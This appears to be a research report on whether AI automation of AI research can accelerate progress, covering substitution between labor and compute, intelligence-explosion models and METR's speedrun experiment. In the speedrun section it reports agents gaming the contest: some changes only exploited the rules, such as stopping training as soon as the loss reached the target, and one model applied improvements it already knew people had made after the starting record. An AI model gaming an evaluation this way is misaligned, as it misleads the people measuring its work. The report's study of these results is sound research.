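When a research project succeeds only if every step goes right, doing more of a step cannot make up for doing it badly. If a project has ten steps and each goes right 90 percent of the time, 35 percent of projects succeed. If AI does eight of the steps perfectly, the success rate rises to 81 percent, a 2.3-fold gain, compared with 25-fold in the task model at σ = 0.5. If AI instead gets each of the eight steps right only 80 percent of the time, the success rate falls to 14 percent, however fast the AI works.

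When every step of a project must succeed, doing some steps better makes improvements to the others more valuable. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success. Raising one step to 95 percent adds 1.9 percentage points to the project's success rate. If AI does eight of the steps perfectly and humans do the other two, the same improvement to one human step adds 4.5 points.

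The limit applies to each project's success rate, not the number of projects. A company that can run ten cheap projects instead of one expensive one gets more successes even at a 14 percent success rate, as long as it can tell which ones worked. Checking becomes the bottleneck if it takes scarce human time.

### More code than people can review

Software companies have faced this problem since AI began to write much of their code. Programmers propose changes to a shared program through pull requests, which colleagues normally review before they are merged. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January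 2024 to April 2026.

Developers adopted AI tools in different months, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose AI use did not change at the same time. Raw output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows as developers use AI more.

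The number of people who reviewed code did not keep up:

| | Before the target was set | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (relative) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers (relative) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or reviewed automatically.

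Human attention was thus scarce, but the company still added the extra code because it let AI do more of the reviewing. If automated review is as good as human review, AI has taken over another task and β has risen. If it is worse, the company has raised its output partly by lowering its standards. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the new code will be to maintain, and they did not measure how much the added code accomplished.

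The gain also depended on the age of the repository. Output rose by 44 percent in repositories that the company had created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Developers had no limit on their use of AI, so money was not the constraint. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

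AI developers show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the second quarter of 2026, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. People reviewed about 80 percent of the other pull requests, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI code. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

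Comments declined much more, and by June 2026 their rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level on pull requests with AI code and to 46 percent on the others. The decline was almost as large where the study detected no AI, so either the study missed a good deal of AI use or reviewers had less time for everything.

Code that passes review still has to be turned into a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The task model can produce such a gap. If σ is 0.5, coding becomes 2.8 times as productive and nothing else changes, then releases rise by 30 percent if coding was originally 36 percent of the work. With the same share, even unlimited coding productivity would raise releases by only 56 percent.

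Other explanations are possible. Each release may contain more than before, and new products may need time to find users. Software companies also must deal with customers, whereas an AI laboratory can use an internal improvement immediately. The evidence shows that counting code overstates the effect of AI on finished work, but it does not give a value of σ for research.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

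Anthropic's figures differ widely depending on the measure. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure showing that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. However, Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress.

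A better approximation to β is the share of research and development that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic estimates that this share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from about 1 percent in the spring. The company divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. It has published only totals.

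If AI did 26 percent of the tasks for free and staff moved to the rest, research effort would rise 1.4-fold if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions (Leontief) and 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5. AI could therefore write 80 percent of code while progress less than doubled. This calculation leaves out the help AI gives people on the other 74 percent of tasks, which would increase the gain, as well as supervision and limits on compute, which would reduce it.

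OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The time people spend helping limits the speedup. If an eight-hour task takes one hour of human help, a researcher can complete at most eight times as many. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

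Some of the remaining tasks don't depend on judgment, and AI is also improving at those that do. Anthropic compared people and AI on decisions about what to do next in a research project. Its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A laboratory's bottleneck may therefore shift from month to month, for example from debugging to choosing experiments.

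### How much must each improvement in AI add?

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid listing tasks altogether. They ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, and whether this is enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition is

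a × b × c > 1

Here a is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The term b is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency improves 2.7-fold (a rise of one in its natural logarithm).

They set a at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing capacity have each roughly tripled every year. They set c at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. The condition then holds if b is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

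Gaining one ECI point requires algorithms about 15 percent better. When a is 1, research effort also has to rise by about 15 percent to keep the growth rate of algorithms from falling. If the extra point itself raises research effort by more than that, the next point comes sooner. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive to keep the growth rate from falling.

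To estimate b, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. A 9 percent gain per point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points, so b is about 9 percent, which is below the threshold.

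In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Their caution is justified because plausible changes to the inputs can reverse the result.

**The return to research.** The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples is for pre-training, mostly before 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of model development, which lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent per point is then enough. The threshold is about 18 percent with the 2.5-fold growth they take from Gundlach and colleagues' work on large models, and over 40 percent with 1.5-fold growth at small scale.

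The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and the figure for experimental compute measures the growth in AI chips worldwide instead. Inference compute for research has grown so fast at OpenAI that total research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year. If algorithms have not improved correspondingly faster, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

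The figure of 6.5 comes from the effect of training compute on ECI scores, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. If many algorithms work well only with more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would add fewer ECI points and the threshold would be higher.

The fourfold gain comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines two models. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff surveyed very likely overestimated their gain. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which over 16 points would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point.

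A fourfold gain in people's productivity raises research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs experiments. If labor's output elasticity is one third, in line with the reported share of salaries in training costs, research effort rises 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

Using an average has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the gain would have been 19 percent for each of those eight, above the threshold. An average of 9 percent over more than a year is therefore weak evidence about the newest models.

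Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate b, based on spending. An older study of the trade-off between training and inference implies that one ECI point increases AI labor as much as 15 to 30 percent more inference compute would. Research effort then rises by that percentage times inference's share of research spending. For b to reach 15 percent, inference would have to make up about half of research spending even at the 30 percent figure, and all of it at the 15 percent figure.

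Since that share is probably still low, this method suggests that b is well below the threshold and probably below 9 percent. But it relies on a study from 2023, before AI agents could do research tasks that take hours.

### Can automation outrun the remaining tasks?

A calculation based on what AI can do today is a poor guide to research output as AI takes over the remaining tasks. If σ is 0.5 and the share of tasks that only people can do halves each year, the ceiling on research output quadruples each year. Output can then grow indefinitely, even though human work limits it at any given time. In that case, how fast AI takes over tasks matters more than how many are left.

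In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research across the whole economy and find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Their model has two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps others, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and higher economic output pays for more research.

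Links between fields can let them accelerate together when neither could alone. As a simplified case, suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware speeds up its own further improvement by 0.6 percent. Neither can sustain an acceleration alone, since that requires a speedup of more than 1 percent. But if the same 1 percent improvement also speeds up improvement in the other technology by 0.5 percent, then a 1 percent improvement in both speeds up further improvement in each by 1.1 percent, which is enough to sustain an acceleration.

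In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere. Humans have no software research tasks left in this scenario, so it does not show what happens when AI can do most but not all of them. Davidson and colleagues' result on fast automation applies to that case, but Chan and colleagues point out that no one has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow research.

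Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computation, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, even reducing that process's computation to zero would only double overall efficiency. AI may find improvements fastest where it can easily check the result, such as in making a finished model run faster. Progress would then surge and stop when those improvements ran out, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

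### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model distinguishes AI capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. The tasks left to humans limit how fast research can go. Greater capability raises that limit, while greater efficiency provides the AI labor needed to approach it.

Neither greater efficiency nor greater capability is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI labor becomes plentiful, but the tasks that people must do still limit research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 researchers and AI labor equivalent to 4,000 more can do at most the work of 5,000 researchers, even if AI can do every task.

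For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both efficiency and the ceiling. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios that must both exceed one:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = g_α / [(1 − σ) × g_R]

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and g_α is the rate of decline in the share of tasks only people can do.

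Tadepalli estimates g_α from METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software.

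With these figures and a σ of 0.61, capability returns are 3.45. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, because efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both returns are above one in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

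The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, matters surprisingly little here, though it is distinct from the elasticity between labor and experiments. It does not appear in the efficiency ratio, and with Tadepalli's other central estimates, capability returns would still be about 1.35 if tasks were Leontief. In his simulations, knowing σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent.

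The high estimate for capability depends on task length being a good measure of how hard a task is to automate. Deciding which project to abandon may take a senior researcher ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. METR's tasks also have checkable results, unlike much research. Counting a task as automated when AI fails half the time is generous too, as the O-ring model shows. Tadepalli replies that only the growth rate of the horizon matters, and that horizons at an 80 percent success rate have grown equally fast. That argument would not hold for research that needs near-perfect reliability if progress at that level were slower.

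The estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. One estimate, based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, is 1.17 a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.36. Another counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well at any scale. It is 0.09 a year, which gives returns of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

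Tadepalli also counts doing a task better as an efficiency gain, equivalent to doing more of it. His model would therefore treat an AI with better judgment than any human researcher only as a larger supply of AI labor. If that judgment also let people learn more from each hour they spent on the remaining tasks, it would raise the ceiling, and his model would understate its effect.

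## What experiments can measure substitution directly?

The most direct way to measure the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labor and experimental compute is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. No one appears to have published such a trial. The closest experiments replace human researchers with AI agents, and they provide more evidence on how well AI replaces people than on how well either replaces compute.

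Random assignment would remove a weakness of estimates from company data, which is that companies choose their mix of staff and chips for reasons outsiders cannot see.

### Doubling each input, and both

Suppose a company randomly divides similar teams into four groups. The first keeps its usual resources, the second gets twice the staff, the third twice the compute and the fourth twice as much of both. If the first group makes 100 units of progress, the other three might make the amounts shown below. The last column assumes the CES function inside Whitfill and Wu's equation for research.

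| Twice the labor | Twice the compute | Twice both | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 174 | 0 |
| 125 | 125 | 200 | 0.3 |
| 125 | 125 | 156 | 1 |
| 125 | 125 | 150 | 2.4 |

In the first row, adding only staff or only compute produces no gain. The results of increasing each input alone are the same across the other rows, yet σ ranges from 0.3 to 2.4. A gain of only 25 percent from doubling staff may mean that a lack of compute holds the team back, or that research has diminishing returns to effort of any kind, which λ represents in the equation. Doubling both inputs leaves their ratio unchanged, so if progress less than doubles, the shortfall must come from λ.

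If σ is one, the separate gains multiply to 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. A larger gain from doubling both means σ is below one, and a smaller gain means it is above one. This holds for any λ and any weight on compute. The four outcomes give three ratios, just enough to solve for σ, λ and the weight.

Doubling the inputs is a weak test, however. If luck and talent make the output of identical teams vary by about 50 percent, then with equal weights and constant returns, the company would need over 500 teams in each group to tell a σ of 0.5 from a σ of one. It would need about seven per group if it multiplied the inputs by ten instead of two.

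The test also depends on how the company measures progress, since a benchmark with a maximum score can make any two inputs look like substitutes. A company could avoid this by taking researchers away and finding how much compute restores the original result. With equal weights on researchers and compute, a team that loses half its researchers needs 1.67 times the compute if σ is 2 and twice the compute if σ is 1, but no amount of compute is enough if σ is 0.5.

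Two practical problems would remain. Teams in the same company share their discoveries, which shrinks the differences between groups. And a team that suddenly gets ten times the chips will at first use them with its old methods, so a trial of a few months measures the short-run σ.

### Proposals for cheaper tests

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments because their estimates were very sensitive to their assumptions. Their central estimates of the returns to research all fell below one when they assumed a σ of one and a weight of two thirds on compute.

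One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each could innovate. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. A further set of experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately. Testing at the largest scale would require a training run of that size, which few organizations can afford.

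An experiment to measure σ has to vary staff as well as compute. Varying compute alone would measure the output elasticity of compute, but it would be a poor way to measure σ, because gains that flatten as compute budgets grow could come from a shortage of labor or from diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomizing both inputs, but consider this expensive and suggest two alternatives. One is to run the experiment with AI labor instead of human labor. A company can give an agent ten times as many tokens without hiring anyone, and can restart a project from the same point as often as it likes. But this would measure the σ between AI labor and compute, which may differ from the σ between human labor and compute.

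The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answers would need to be very precise. Suppose a manager expects 1.3 times the progress from twice the researchers and 1.4 times from twice the compute. A guess of 1.7 times for doubling both would then imply that σ is about 4, while a guess of 1.9 would imply that it is about 0.7. Few managers could justify choosing one guess over the other. Questions about tenfold changes would distinguish these values of σ better, but managers have less experience with changes that large.

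No published survey seems to have asked all three questions. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews from March 2025 that included a question similar to the first, but about a much larger change. Five researchers at AI companies considered how much faster a past project would have gone with 900 times the cognitive labor, including AI workers that ran 30 times as fast as people. They saw experimental compute as a likely bottleneck. Their answers can't be used to estimate σ because the interviews had no matching questions about compute.

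Surveys about AI's present effects show that such judgments can be unreliable. When METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. METR suspects its staff answered lower because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Agents with a compute budget

Several recent experiments give AI agents a limited amount of compute for research. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. Agents that used more compute did not produce better models. GPU-hours had a correlation of −0.21 with people's ratings of the models and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000.

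The correlation of −0.21 does not show that skill can replace compute, because the agents chose how much compute to use and differed in ability. A weak agent may use up its budget because its first attempts fail. With only ten agents, the correlation is also indistinguishable from zero. Learning about σ would require giving the same agent different compute budgets at random.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) held compute fixed and compared AI with people. They wanted to measure how well a researcher designs experiments and interprets the results, so they had the same coding agent carry out every experiment. Each attempt at one of eight tasks, such as choosing training data or pre-training a language model, could use 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four experts took part, and the human benchmark for each task was the best attempt by any expert who tried it.

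The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt.

Better research labor therefore saved compute, and a similar saving across a whole laboratory would raise the ceiling on research. But the ratio compares two kinds of researcher at a single compute budget, so it does not show how much compute more of the same labor would save, or whether the saving would shrink as labor became abundant. Jaffe and Sherburn set no limit on the tokens a model could use to think, so a version of their experiment with several token limits and several compute budgets would come close to the ideal trial.

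The saving is also measured in time on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments per round. A trial that doubled compute by adding chips could therefore give a different σ from one that doubled the hours.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon to measure how much human labor AI can replace after accounting for all costs. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only at budgets below this level.

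METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated the cost of human labor. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 percent faster, or about 14 hours per percentage point. An AI model that read all the contributions estimated 10 hours per point, but it had underestimated the six known cases, and correcting for this raised its estimate to about 16. At $150 an hour, METR rounded the cost of a 1 percent speedup to $2,500. The cost per percentage point had stayed surprisingly steady since early 2025, but METR calls the figure highly uncertain, partly because it leaves out the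 work behind ideas that contributors took from published papers.

METR then let six AI models work alone, starting from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had continuous access to 32 H100s. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when measured repeatedly. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent.

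For $10,000, people would have achieved about 4 percent at METR's rate. The horizons depend heavily on that rate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 lies beyond the largest budget METR tested, so it requires an assumption about what the agent would have found with more money.

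Not all of the speedup was useful either. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the agents' ideas. Those ideas accounted for 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs." Some changes only exploited the rules, for instance by stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target.

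These results are evidence that AI and human researchers are not perfect substitutes, at least for the models METR tested. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had come out since. METR also didn't test people working with AI, which is the usual arrangement in laboratories, though it thinks this combination could be better than either alone.

The study does not test substitution between labor and compute. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the agents' costs in most runs, and METR thinks the agents used their chips wastefully because the chips were always available. As an agent spent more, its token use and GPU time rose together. The study therefore measures the returns to spending more on both, much like the fourth group in the ideal trial, but no group increased only one of them.

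The human contributors used a very different mix of labor and computing. The two METR interviewed each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, or roughly 6 to 8 percent of the combined cost. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR therefore left computing out of the human costs, which slightly favors the humans.

### Easy gains first

Cunningham had already described why agents might start fast and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. An agent finds apples more cheaply but can only reach those up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share left on the tree is

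h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the apples, and each $1,000 buys a search rate of 0.1 for people and 0.5 for agents. The table shows the share of apples each would pick alone.

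| Budget | People | Agent | Human spending that would match the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 16% | $1,700 |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% | $4,400 |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% | $5,100 |

In a trial with a budget of $1,000, a dollar of AI labor would appear to replace $1.70 of human labor, but at $10,000 it replaces only 51 cents. Running a second agent barely helps, because it looks for the same easy gains. With these numbers, a company should spend about the first $2,000 on agents and the rest on people.

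A short trial of labor and compute could go wrong in the same way. Some easy improvements, such as removing wasted steps from a program, need hardly any experiments. If agents found these first, extra AI labor would seem to make up for missing compute, and σ would look high. Once only ideas that need large experiments remained, the same labor might achieve little. Cunningham and Shetty leave scarce compute out of their model, so this extends their argument.

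The starting point also affects the results. An agent that starts from work other agents have already improved will look worse than it is. Record 78 already included some AI contributions, which may have lowered METR's results. Starting from an old record can make an agent look better than it is, because it may know what people did next. In runs that METR discarded, Opus 4.7 set out to apply "known speedrun improvements" that people had made after the starting record.

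METR's curves broadly fit the model, with quick early gains and slow progress afterward. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, so the limit on what they can achieve is not sharp. Cunningham and Shetty are also vague about where that limit lies, valuing an agent's improvements as of March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

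Short trials can also underestimate agents. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark on making AI software run faster, compared one long run by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 with the best of two or four short runs that used the same total GPU-hours. The long run did better in nine of twelve comparisons, including all four on complete systems. On the smallest components, the best of four short runs did about as well. Estimates of σ from short and long trials could therefore differ in either direction, depending on whether the agents run out of easy gains or build on what they have learned.

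### From small models to frontier laboratories

A speedrun experiment takes about 0.2 GPU-hours, or 40 cents at $2 an hour. When experiments are that cheap, ideas will be the bottleneck even if σ is far below one, because compute is abundant. The contributor's remark is therefore weak evidence about a laboratory where a test can cost millions of dollars. METR notes that the value of a new pre-training method for the largest models may only become clear after millions have been spent.

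Some results from small models carry over to large ones. Contributors invented the Muon optimizer for the speedrun, and developers later used it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. But how well many algorithms work depends on scale, so an agent that does well on a small model may not find what a large one needs. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do worst at pre-training, where feedback is slow and expensive, and better at tasks such as improving prompts. Small trials are probably a fair guide to frontier work that is cheap to check, but a poor guide to designing the largest models.

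The most recent evidence from inside an AI lab suggests a larger effect than the speedrun did. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

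Newer models, and people who work alongside them, may explain much of the difference from the July study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and that AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

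Even if AI labor caused the whole doubling, this would not show that σ is high, because the ceiling with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights is twice the original pace. A speedup well beyond twofold would be more informative if Anthropic also disclosed how much its experimental compute had grown.

An AI company could learn more by running the four-group trial with agents on models of several sizes. If training data grows in proportion to the model, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times the compute to train. An experiment that costs 40 cents on the speedrun model would then cost $40 at 1.2 billion parameters and $4,000 at 12 billion. Five hundred experiments at 12 billion parameters would cost $2 million, which is little next to the billions that leading companies spend on research compute. If the weight on compute rose or σ fell as models got larger, results from small models would overstate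 how far labor can replace experiments at the frontier.
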